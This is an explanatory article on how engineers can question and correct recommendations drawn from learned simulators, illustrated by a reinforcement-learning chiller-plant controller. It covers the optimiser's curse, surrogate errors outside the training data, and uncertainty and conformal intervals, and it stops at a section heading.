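# Human oversight of learned simulators in engineering: questioning, overriding and correcting their recommendations

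## Learned simulators and how recommendations are drawn from them

A learned simulator is a model fitted to data that predicts how a physical system will behave, such as how much electricity a cooling plant will use over the next 15 minutes, how much drag a car body will have, or where a storm will be on a given day. Because the simulator runs quickly, a program can use it to test thousands of possible actions or designs, pick the one with the best predicted result, and send that to an engineer or directly to a machine. Human oversight means that a person can question, stop or change the recommendation, and correct the simulator when it turns out to be wrong. How much of this is feasible depends on the kind of simulator and how the program used it to search for the best option.

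### Solvers, learned simulators and policies

The older way to simulate a physical system is to use a physics-based solver. Engineers write down the equations that govern the system, divide space and time into small pieces, and have a computer solve the large set of algebraic equations that results. Solvers can be very accurate, but they are often very slow. *CANTO* (2026), a study of automated aerodynamic design, used about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps to simulate the flow around each shape. Repeating such a simulation for ten thousand shapes to find the best one would be impractical.

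Hence the surrogate model, a learned simulator trained to imitate a slower physics-based simulation. An engineer runs the solver on, say, a few hundred inputs, records the outputs, and fits a cheap function to the pairs. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, write the relation as

x(μ) ≈ S(μ),

where μ is the list of inputs (dimensions, speeds, temperatures), x is the true response and S is the surrogate. Someone has to choose which inputs to sample, which family of functions S may come from (polynomials, neural networks and so on), and what "≈" means, that is, which measure of mismatch the fit should make small. The idea is much older than modern machine learning: Box and Wilson were fitting "response surfaces" in 1951. Giacomini and Díez also count models fitted directly to measurements as surrogates. For oversight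 the narrower sense is the more useful one, because it guarantees that a slower original exists and that an engineer with doubts can go and run it.

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what follows from each possible action. In the notation of Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, a tutorial for roboticists, a one-step world model is

y(t+1) ~ p( · | o(t), a(t) ).

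Given the current sensor readings, o(t), and a candidate action, a(t), a world model returns a probability distribution over what comes next, y(t+1). A convincing prediction is of little use for choosing an action if it does not respond properly to that action, so *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not apply the term to models that only generate plausible future video. Surrogates and world models overlap. A surrogate of a cooling plant is also a world model if its inputs include valve positions. But engineers often fit world models to logs from the real system, and then there may be no slower simulator to consult.

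A policy takes in observations and outputs an action, and it need not predict anything in between. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots, some of which learn from video prediction in training but generate no predicted future when they act. A world model does not control anything by itself; it needs a planner or some other decision-making component, as Zhang, Zeng and Zhang stress.

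Musgrave and Bhattacharjee (2025) give an example of control by policy in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*. They trained a policy to schedule the chillers that serve nine buildings on an Australian campus, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial, error and a numerical reward. They report electricity savings of up to 28% against the existing rules. Their system includes a learned forecast of cooling demand, but the policy's output is a schedule of flow rates. An engineer who wonders why the flow is so high one afternoon cannot look up the rejected alternatives and their predicted consequences, because this kind of policy does not have to produce any. Searching a simulator does produce them, and the computer holds them in memory at least briefly.

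### Predictions, recommendations and commands

People who work with these systems often confuse three outputs. A *prediction* is a claim about what will happen under a given action, for example, that the plant will draw 520 kilowatts with the supply water at 44°F. A *recommendation* is the action or design that scores best when a program searches the simulator's predictions. A *command* is the instruction that the equipment carries out.

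Writing the recommendation as a formula shows how much goes into it besides the simulator:

a* = the action a in A that minimises J(ŷ(s, a)), subject to c(ŷ(s, a)) ≤ u.

Only ŷ, the predicted result of taking action a in state s, comes from the simulator. People chose everything else: the objective J, the constrained quantities c, their limits u, and the set A of actions that the program may consider at all. So an engineer can disagree with a recommendation without disputing a single prediction. (Weather forecasting is the limiting case. It yields predictions and no recommendation until somebody adds a decision, such as whether to close a bridge.)

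Some programs search by sampling many candidates and scoring each one. Others follow a gradient. *CANTO*, for example, computes how predicted drag changes with each design variable, then starts from the best design in its dataset and adjusts it step by step to lower the predicted drag. Controllers that run continuously often use *model predictive control*, which plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, takes new measurements and plans again. A gradient search may settle on a nearby optimum and miss a better design elsewhere, and a sampling search can only return something it sampled, so a recommendation labelled "best" is only the best of what the program tried.

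Between the recommendation and the command there is usually more machinery, and sometimes a person.

### A chiller plant run by searching a learned model

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that illustrates all of this and is small enough to follow. The system is several years old and its networks are tiny by current standards, but few later accounts of a deployed controller explain the steps so fully. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-management systems, and adapted an algorithm first used on Google's own data centres.

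A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building. Pumps send the water round the building, where it picks up heat. Chillers, which are refrigeration machines, move that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release the heat to the air, mostly by evaporation. Operators or a program normally give each piece of equipment a *setpoint*, a target such as "chilled water at 44°F", and a local controller adjusts valves and motors until the measurement matches the target. A fixed set of rules called the Sequence of Operations ordinarily determines the setpoints and which machines run.

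Luo and colleagues changed how setpoints were chosen but kept the local controllers. Every five minutes their program took in 50 sensor values, selected from 176 available, and considered settings for 12 action variables. At one site these included the temperature targets of three chillers (40 to 52°F), the target for the cooling towers, the condenser-water flow (700 to 5,400 gallons a minute) and the number of pumps running. A neural network used the 50 sensor values and 12 settings to make 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's average power draw. The other 24 were for quantities that had to stay within limits, such as the temperature of the water going out to the building. The network predicted the highest value in that period for quantities with an upper limit and the lowest value for those with a lower limit.

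The team called this network an "action value function", a term from reinforcement learning, and wrote that they had no simulator, meaning a detailed simulation of the plant. The network is still a world model by the definition above, but a narrow one, because it returns a few summary figures rather than a minute-by-minute course of events.

The program used an *ensemble* of ten such networks. All ten had the same structure and learned from the same records, but each started from different random numbers and received the data in a different order. Their answers tend to agree where records are plentiful and scatter where records are thin, so the program used the standard deviation of the answers, σ, as a rough measure of doubt alongside their mean, μ. The team retrained the ensemble every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 10,000 examples for each month of operation.

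One decision then went as follows.

1. The program generated candidate actions, discarding any that broke one of 59 fixed rules about the settings themselves, and kept about 100,000. (A coarse grid without the rules would have held some 10 million.)
2. For each candidate the ensemble gave a mean and a standard deviation for power and for each of the 24 constrained quantities.
3. The program threw out every candidate for which μ + ασ exceeded the limit on a constrained quantity. The team set α, the weight on doubt, to 1.
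4. Among the survivors it picked the candidate with the lowest μ + ασ for power, a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

Separate hand-written rules determined how many chillers to run, because the plant may not switch a chiller on and off more than once in two hours and a 15-minute forecast is too short to base that choice on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three candidates are on the table, and that the outgoing water must not rise above 45°F.

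| Candidate | Predicted power, μ and σ (kW) | μ + σ (kW) | Predicted peak water temperature, μ and σ (°F) | μ + σ (°F) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warmer chilled water | 500, 10 | 510 | 44.6, 0.6 | 45.2 | discarded |
| B: much colder condenser water | 520, 40 | 560 | 44.0, 0.5 | 44.5 | kept |
| C: small change from present settings | 535, 10 | 545 | 43.8, 0.2 | 44.0 | recommended |

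C is recommended even though its mean predicted power is the highest of the three. A has the lowest mean and would probably stay within the temperature limit, but not by a wide enough margin. B has a lower mean than C, but the ten networks disagree too much about it. If α is lowered to 0.5, the pessimistic temperature for A drops to 44.9°F, so A passes the filter and wins easily at 505 kW. The recommendation changes even though the plant, the weather and all ten networks are the same, so an operator who asked only whether the predictions were accurate would not find the reason.

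In a random 5% of decisions, the program rewarded uncertainty instead of penalising it, using μ − σ for power. B then scores 480 kW and C 525 kW. The program drew a candidate at random, with odds that favoured better scores, so B would come up about 61% of the time if the scores enter the team's formula in kilowatts. The purpose was to try promising actions that the records did not cover and add the results to the next day's training data. With 288 decisions in a day, about 14 would be experiments of this sort. They went through the same constraint filter, but an engineer would be wrong to read one as the program's best estimate of the setting that uses the least power.

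The chosen action was still only a recommendation, because the building-management system ran its own safety checks and could alter the action before passing it to the equipment. If no candidate passed the filter, control went back to the Sequence of Operations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the arrangement as supervisory because the learned part tunes the targets of a controller that people already trust. Once an operator had switched the system on, it ran every five minutes without anyone approving individual recommendations.

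### What the trials found

Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each of two real plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the learned system and Trane's rules so that both met similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The team excluded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned system used about 9% less energy at the university and about 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and it kept within the limits about as often as the rules did.

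The chiller trials were well designed by the standards of the field. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers that tested advanced control in occupied homes and commercial buildings, and judged that 71% used protocols that could give unreliable estimates of the savings. They recommend a measured baseline in the same building and a test of at least a week, ideally a month or more; the chiller trials had both. Among the tests they considered reliable, the average cost saving in commercial buildings was 13%. Cost and energy savings are different measures, but the chiller results at least look ordinary beside that average, which counts in their favour.

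There are also reasons to be cautious about these results. The team that built the system also measured its performance. Both trials ran in the season between warm and cool weather, and the savings were larger on cool days with light loads than on hot days with heavy ones, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little to optimise. A midsummer trial might well have shown smaller savings. On the other hand, Trane's rules had been retuned before the trials began, so the savings might have been larger at an average plant. The results also don't show which part of the algorithm produced the savings, because the team made many changes and had no time to test each one separately. These included a fix for early networks whose predictions didn't depend on the proposed actions, and tests to catch that fault.

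Some of what the controller did differently is known. It often set the condenser water colder than the rules did, which uses more power in the cooling towers but saves even more in the chillers. At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The controller would then set that chiller to 47°F, and the water in the main pipe came out at 45°F, just within the limit. Any supervisor who knew the limit and saw the setpoint would have taken it for an error.

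### Where engineers use learned simulators now

Design offices use surrogates mainly to choose which few candidates to check with a full simulation. In *CANTO*, the surrogate learned from 400 solver runs, an optimiser searched it for low-drag shapes, and the researchers ran the optimised shapes through the full solver. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) proposes a similar process for a car maker's daily work. The surrogate ranks large batches of shapes. The solver then checks the top few, along with any shape for which the surrogate's confidence is low or which lies outside the region it learned from. The new solver results go into the next round of training. The paper says this can shorten the path from design to shortlist from weeks to hours, though that is a projection for mature use, not a measured result. *The Past and Future of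 AI Scientists* (2026) warns against letting a surrogate silently replace the simulation it imitates. Designers have time to run the solver because car body design does not require a decision every few minutes.

In plants, the learned simulator tends to sit closer to the controls. Many engineers use the term *digital twin* for a simulation kept in step with one particular installation by its sensor data. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that surrogates have replaced fluid-dynamics solvers in data-centre control loops because the solvers are too slow. The survey also criticises researchers for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to the energy saved.

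In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of the heat flows in a server room to past operating data, used it to help train a policy, and let the policy set fan speeds and valve openings in a working commercial data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, they report cooling energy savings of 14 to 21% with no breach of the safety limits. Unlike in the chiller plant, a supervisor has no ranked list of candidates to inspect, because the learned model is used to shape the policy beforehand and the policy chooses the action directly at run time. Neither approach is yet routine in ordinary buildings. Khabbazi and colleagues found no widespread industry adoption, and only 13 of the 104 papers they reviewed discussed the cost of installing and maintaining such systems, or the difficulties involved.

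Learned simulators are now in daily use in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into operation in February 2025 alongside its existing physics-based model, so forecasters can compare the two.

Researchers use the term "world model" most often in robotics and driving, where practice is also hardest to summarise. Some robots use a world model much as the chiller plant did, to compare actions before taking them, while others use one only in training. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for more of the second use, with the learning program training mostly inside a learned simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and using the real world mainly to collect data and to test. An error in the simulator then becomes part of how the policy behaves on the road or in the warehouse, and people can't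 see it in any individual recommendation.

Progress varies by setting. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) judge that some autonomous vehicles and warehouse robots work reliably within bounded areas, while most robot demonstrations remain short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories. One co-author runs a company that builds world models, which makes this modest assessment easier to believe. The brief also finds that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to judge a world model meant for safety-critical use. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey that compares world models with conventional simulators, finds that world models fall short in how precisely users can control them, how much they report about the state of the simulated world, and how far anyone can verify their output.

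## Why a recommendation can fail although the simulator is accurate

Engineers usually check a learned simulator by holding back some of the records, having the simulator predict them, and averaging the errors. A small average error means the predictions are good for conditions like those in the records. But a recommendation is a single action, often an untried one, that a program picked from thousands because its predicted result looked best. That action can be a poor choice even when the average error is tiny. The cause may be the search, the data, the length of the forecast, or the goal people gave the program.

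### How a search picks out errors

Suppose a chiller plant would draw 500 kW under each of 1,000 settings, so no setting saves power. A simulator predicts the power for each setting, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 kW. It looks excellent on held-out records, where it is typically off by about 8 kW, or 1.6%.

Now a program picks the setting with the lowest prediction. The lowest of 1,000 such predictions lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen setting has a predicted power draw of about 468 kW. The engineer sees a 6% saving that does not exist. With 100,000 candidates, roughly as many as the chiller program scored for each decision, the prediction would be about 456 kW.

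Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the general effect. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the option with the best estimate is too favourable on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to power use as follows. Let b be the setting that truly uses least power and c the setting with the lowest prediction, and write P for true power and P̂ for predicted power. Then

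P(c) − P̂(c) ≥ P(b) − P̂(c) ≥ P(b) − P̂(b).

The first step holds because no setting truly uses less than b, and the second holds because no setting has a lower prediction than c. The errors don't affect which setting is b, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the engineer's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. For options of equal true value, it is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the search is then more likely to pick the one that is truly best. The original paper overstated how fast it shrinks, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives the right figures. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations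 (the original paper had 0.22), and the search finds the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07. The effect is therefore largest when options are nearly equal, and a plant that people have already tuned well has many settings nearly as good as its best one.

**Correlated errors.** If the simulator reads 30 kW too high for every setting, the ranking does not change. Only the part of the error that differs between settings can change it. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.75 the phantom saving in the example is 16 kW instead of 32. Real simulators usually give similar errors for similar settings, so 100,000 candidates behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, and the worked example is too pessimistic for the chiller plant. However, a whole group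 of similar settings can share a favourable error, and then looking at the runners-up won't reveal it.

Pessimistic scoring helps when the uncertainty σ varies between settings. If σ is the same for every setting, the chiller program's penalty of ασ doesn't change which setting it recommends. The penalty raises the winner's score from 468 to 478 kW, which is still 22 kW too low.

In another invented case, 900 of 1,000 settings are familiar, actually use 500 kW, and have prediction errors of 2 kW. The other 100 are unfamiliar, actually use 510 kW, and have errors of 10 kW. A search on the plain predictions picks an unfamiliar, worse setting about 99% of the time. With α = 1 it still does so about half the time, and with α = 2 about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the program estimates its uncertainty correctly, but an ensemble's spread is only a rough guide to that uncertainty.

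Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one expected beforehand. If experience suggests that the true differences between settings have a standard deviation of about 5 kW, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 kW, Bayes' rule keeps only a fifth of any predicted saving, so 32 kW becomes about 6 kW. Ben-Haim objects on practical grounds, asking where the engineer gets these probability distributions.

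### What optimisers do to design surrogates

Designers have good evidence that an accurate simulator can recommend a design that fails, because they can run the slower solver on the winning design and compare the results. *HFORD* (2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny inductors for radio chips. The surrogate predicts that a design will meet its target almost exactly, but the electromagnetic solver shows that it misses badly, even though the surrogate had good accuracy on held-out designs.

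One reason is that an optimiser can leave the region covered by the training data. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, trained surrogates on the airflow around about 28,600 wing sections. They then collected 3,409 sections that optimisers had visited during real design tasks, and measured how far each was from its five nearest neighbours in the training data. The median distance was about 35 times that of a random validation set. About 98% of the visited shapes were further from their neighbours than 95% of the training shapes were from theirs, compared with 10% of the validation shapes. A validation score therefore measures accuracy on shapes that are mostly much closer to the training data than those the optimiser visits. Among the visited shapes, one case in ten had a drag error nearly four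 times the median or worse, and a search for low drag is liable to select such cases.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, shows the same effect in varying strength. For wing sections, the surrogate's average error in drag can be as low as 0.37% in smooth flow. When optimisers used it to search for the best ratio of lift to drag, the winning design's ratio was off by about 9%, and some designs along the way were off by up to 18%. These errors are not strictly comparable with the 0.37%, because errors in lift and drag can add up in a ratio. In a task where the section had to perform well in several flight conditions at once, no winning design was off by more than 2.67%. Perhaps a design can mislead that kind of search only if the surrogate's errors favour it in every condition. For passenger cars, every optimiser found shapes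 with very low predicted drag, but they had visibly drooping rears that no car maker would build.

Poor designs can come from the surrogate or from a weak optimiser. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) separates the two causes by keeping the optimiser and replacing the surrogate with the full solver at every step. The share of successful designs was then the highest of all the methods tried. The surrogate alone did much worse on designs meant to block a band of frequencies. It did better on designs meant to let a band through, possibly because these were more common in its training data.

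*Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) optimised 20 car shapes with each of several methods and re-simulated the results with a solver. The gap between the surrogate's drag coefficient and the solver's was smallest, at 0.041, for the method that kept shapes closest to the training data, and ranged from 0.045 to 0.061 for the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the surrogate predicted only pressure drag while the solver computed total drag, so some of the gap was not caused by the search.

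Surrogate-driven searches sometimes succeed. *EngiBench* (2025) cites work on turbomachinery in which they matched the simulator's own best trade-offs, and experiments confirmed the designs. It also reports that some problems, such as power electronics, remain hard even for its more advanced methods. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) describes a sensible arrangement in which the surrogate provides a direction for each change and simulator results determine which change to keep, though this requires more simulator runs.

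### Good predictions that ignore the action

A simulator can also predict well without having learned how the engineer's choices affect the outcome. Suppose weather and cooling load make a plant's power vary with a standard deviation of 100 kW, and the setpoints add an independent variation of 10 kW. A model that captures the effects of weather and load perfectly but leaves out the setpoints explains 99% of the variance, yet it is useless for choosing setpoints because it predicts the same power for every candidate.

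This happened at the chiller plant, where Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of records from the Sequence of Operations, a set of deterministic rules that kept many settings at the same value throughout. If a setting never changes, the records contain no information about the effect of changing it, and if it changes only when the weather does, a network can attribute the whole effect to the weather. When the team changed the proposed action, the early networks' predictions often did not change at all. The ordinary measure of error had not revealed the problem, because a network could score well on such data from the sensor readings alone.

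The repair took two steps. The team first cut down the inputs, giving each group of predictions only the actions that directly affect it and a few sensor readings. This sometimes increased the average error, but the team accepted that to get networks that responded properly to actions. The networks still had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affects total power, although these pumps use a lot of it. So the team, despite being under pressure for data, discarded the records from the old rules, which were about ten times as plentiful as the rest, and trained only on data from periods when the learned controller had been trying varied settings.

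### Errors that build up over many steps

Many simulators predict one short step ahead. To predict further ahead, a program uses each prediction, including any error in it, as the starting point for the next.

How much a simulator's small errors accumulate depends on the physical system. Suppose a simulator is wrong by 0.1°F at each five-minute step, always in the same direction, and a program uses it to predict two hours ahead, or 24 steps. If the system neither damps nor amplifies a disturbance, the final error is 2.4°F. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, the total stays below 1°F. If each step enlarges it by 10%, the total reaches almost 9°F. A one-step test would measure the same 0.1°F error in all three cases.

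*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration on artificial tasks. A simple learned model, which looks up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions, answered every one-step question of a familiar kind correctly, but only 77% of its multi-step runs were exactly right. A planner using this model scored 5.7, while a planner using the true rules scored 7.5. A lookup table is one of the crudest kinds of learned model, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how a modern network would perform.

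Frequent measurement, as in model predictive control, limits the problem. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), a system that plays puzzle games with a world model it writes for itself, goes further by comparing each prediction with what then happens and cancelling the rest of the plan if they don't match. A mistaken plan can still continue where the model makes no prediction.

The chiller networks avoided feedback by predicting the next 15 minutes in one step, but this limited how far ahead they could predict. Besides leaving the number of chillers to hand-written rules, the team gave up on controlling the order in which chillers take turns, because that order can change only every few weeks.

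### Limits that nobody wrote down

A recommendation could still be bad even if the simulator were perfect and none of the problems above occurred. The program minimises its objective within its constraints, and anything else the engineer cares about has no effect on the result. Better predictions can even make the recommendation worse, because they let the search reach the limits of the written constraints more reliably. Some constraints may be missing, since the old rules never came near many of the system's limits and nobody had needed to write them down.

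Luo and colleagues found it very hard to specify which situations the program should avoid. Facility managers could tell at once whether something was wrong with a situation, but they had never had to list every bad situation in advance as inequalities. After many discussions, the list had 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. Some were simple, such as keeping a temperature at or below 45°F. One limited a temperature by a nested formula of maximums and minimums over six other quantities, some measured and some that the manager might change. The team also considered letting the program break a limit in return for a penalty, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty should be.

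Most of the mistakes the team describes were constraints that were too tight. Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another and left no permitted action, which was obvious because the program returned nothing. In other cases, the team compared the two controllers and found that the old rule-based controller took actions the learned system would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints. A missing constraint is harder to find this way, because the program still returns an answer and its predictions for that answer may be correct. Somebody who knows the plant has to notice that the answer is a bad idea.

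### When a nearly perfect model still loses

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) directly measures how poor decisions can be even when the world model is accurate. Each world model is a program that a language model writes from the rules of a board game. The program computes the next position after any move, and a planner uses it to search for good moves. To be accepted, the program must get every transition right in about 40 random games.

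Aguilar Martín took a small chess-like game and added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. The tiebreak decided about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. To isolate its effect, he wrote a model by hand that left it out. That model can pass the test with a perfect score, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. But the planner using it won 40.4% of games against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even match (2,400 games for each figure). Among the models that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules, those that passed the test did worse still, winning 34.5%.

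The chance that the test misses a rule is easy to compute. If the rule shows up in a fraction r of random games, then N games all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

For r = 0.0253, this probability is 36% with 40 games, 13% with 80, and under 1% with 200. The expected harm is this probability multiplied by the harm caused by not knowing the rule.

He built the game to produce this result, and it took some searching to find one that did. On small games with complete rules, he found no gap. Every model that passed the test was also accurate in the positions the planner reached. In Connect Four, the rules that mattered to a skilled player also came up often in random play. Board games also have exact rules, which a cooling plant doesn't. But plants do have rare regimes. Some can switch to "free cooling" in cold weather, when the compressors are off and the actions and constraints are different.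 A simulator tested on summer records would have been tested on few examples of this.

He proves that the drop in win rate can't exceed the probability that, during a game, the planner consults the model about a situation where the model is wrong. Errors in situations that the search never reaches therefore do no harm, and which situations it reaches depends on the task. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) applies the same idea to aircraft. It requires the surrogate to be trustworthy only along the manoeuvres that the current design would fly, and rechecks it as the design changes. A designer with a solver can test a surrogate at any point the search consulted, but a plant operator can measure only the result of the action the plant took, not what the other 99,999 actions would have done.

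## Uncertainty estimates and the range in which a simulator can be trusted

An engineer who receives a recommendation usually wants to know how far off the underlying prediction could be and whether anyone has tested the simulator in conditions like the current ones. A simulator may give a narrow error bar for conditions that nobody has tested, and a wide one for thoroughly tested conditions that are hard to predict.

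### Noise, ignorance and untested conditions

Suppose a chiller plant has identical sensor readings and settings on two afternoons, but draws 510 kW on one and 530 kW on the other. Something unmeasured differed, perhaps the wind over the cooling towers, and more records of the same kind won't remove the scatter. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this *aleatory* uncertainty, meaning variation inherent in the system. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. For example, if the records contain only a few hours with very cold condenser water, several quite different curves fit them equally well, and nobody can tell which is right.

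Surrogates complicate this a little. A physics-based solver normally gives the same answer every time for the same input, so there is no noise to learn, but the surrogate still makes errors because it can't reproduce every detail of the solver's output. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, call this leftover error model discrepancy and estimate it separately. (CAE is computer-aided engineering.)

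The range of validity is the set of conditions in which someone has shown the simulator to be accurate enough for a stated use. It depends on what people have tested, so a simulator can still be accurate outside it. NASA calls this range the "domain of validation" and distinguishes it from the wider limits within which a model can run. Outside the domain of validation but within those wider limits, the program still returns a number and gives no error message.

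The range in which a learned simulator can be trusted is hard to determine. The chiller networks took 62 inputs (50 sensor values and 12 settings), so testing every combination of just one high and one low value per input would take 2⁶² runs, more than four billion billion. In practice, people test on a sample of records and assume that later conditions will resemble those in the sample.

### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

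The chiller program estimated its uncertainty from the spread of predictions across the networks in its ensemble. If five networks predict 495, 498, 503, 504 and 510 kW, the ensemble's prediction is the mean, 502 kW, and the standard deviation is about 6 kW.

A standard deviation computed from so few answers is rough. If K networks behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, it would typically be off by a fraction of 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 35% for five networks and 24% for the chiller program's ten. A worse problem is that the networks share their data and structure, so they can also share a mistake. The calculation doesn't compare the query with the training data, so the standard deviation rises in unfamiliar conditions only if the networks happen to disagree there. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation because it trains one network and runs it many times with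 random parts switched off, has the same limitation.

A Gaussian process makes the comparison with the data explicit. The engineer assumes that the outputs at two inputs are correlated, and that the correlation r falls with the distance d between them, for example as

r = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose that before any test the engineer expects an output of m, with a standard deviation of s, and that one exact test then gives y. At distance d from that test, the Gaussian process gives

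mean = m + r(y − m), standard deviation = s√(1 − r²).

With m = 500 kW, s = 30 kW, ℓ = 4°F of condenser-water temperature and a test result of 540 kW, the prediction 2°F away from the test is 535 kW with a standard deviation of 14 kW. At 8°F away it is 505 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW, which is nearly what the engineer assumed before the test. With many tests the formulas become matrix equations, but the behaviour is the same. For given values of s and ℓ, the standard deviation depends only on the temperatures at which the tests were run, not on their results. If ℓ is too long, the standard deviation will be too small far from the data.

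A car body has thousands of surface points, and distances between raw inputs of that kind mean little. Engineers therefore often use a neural network to turn the inputs into a shorter list of features, and apply the Gaussian process to those. Tangsali and colleagues point out that the network may give an unfamiliar shape the same features as a familiar one, in which case the Gaussian process will not report more uncertainty.

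### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a simulator's past errors into an interval. It works with any simulator and doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. For a 90% interval with 200 held-out runs, the steps are:

1. Train the simulator on other data, then have it predict all 200 runs.
2. Record the absolute error of each prediction and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
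3. Compute 0.9 × (200 + 1) = 180.9, round up, and take the 181st smallest error.
4. For a new query, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 181st smallest error is 17 kW and the new prediction is 520 kW, the interval runs from 503 to 537 kW.

If the new run comes from the same source as the 200, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the errors are ranked. The probability that it is no larger than the 181st smallest is therefore 181/201, or 90.05%. This argument requires only *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 201 runs would not change their joint probability. It holds even for a bad simulator, but the interval is then wide.

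The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 200 calibration runs the engineer might have drawn. The true coverage for any one set typically differs from 90% by about two percentage points. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports 89.11% coverage with 200 calibration runs, well within that variation. With 20 runs the typical difference is about six points, and with fewer than nine no finite 90% interval exists. Small sets are common because simulation runs take a lot of computing time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) is written for people who build surrogates and have only small sets.

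The 90% is also an average over conditions. If one day in ten is very hot, an interval that covers the true value on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of very hot ones is still a valid 90% interval. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) addressed similar unevenness between cars by normalising the errors case by case. The intervals became more conservative overall, but fewer cars had low coverage.

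### When an optimiser picks the input

The guarantee no longer holds when a program picks the query because its prediction looks good. In the earlier example, 1,000 settings all truly use 500 kW, and the search picks one with a prediction of about 468 kW. If the errors are normally distributed, the 181st smallest of 200 held-out errors will be about 16 kW, and about 900 of the 1,000 intervals will contain the true value, as guaranteed. But the interval for the chosen setting runs from 452 to 484 kW, which excludes the true value.

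The winner's interval holds only if none of the 1,000 predictions is more than 16 kW too low. Each prediction has a 95% chance of meeting that condition, so the probability that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Even with ten candidates, the nominal 90% interval covers the winner only 60% of the time, and with 100 candidates less than 1%. Exchangeability fails because the search tends to select settings with large errors in one direction. As with the optimiser's curse in general, real differences between settings and correlated errors soften the effect, but they do not restore the guarantee.

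To correct the interval, a design team could calibrate it on the winning designs of past searches. The team would run the solver on the winners of 200 searches, compute the surrogate's error on each, and use the 181st smallest error as the interval's margin. The interval would then cover the next winner about 90% of the time, provided that the next search resembles the earlier ones and nobody has retrained the surrogate in between. A plant collects such errors without extra effort because it measures the result of every recommendation it carries out. The weather and the equipment change over time, however, so these errors are only roughly exchangeable.

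The problem does not arise when the decision doesn't affect the predicted quantity. For example, a program can put a conformal interval on tomorrow's outdoor temperature and then choose the chiller schedule that does best across the interval, because the schedule doesn't affect the temperature outdoors. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) extends conformal guarantees to surrogates that predict whole fields, such as a flow, and combines them with this kind of predict-then-optimise decision step.

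### Checking for novelty and for broken physics

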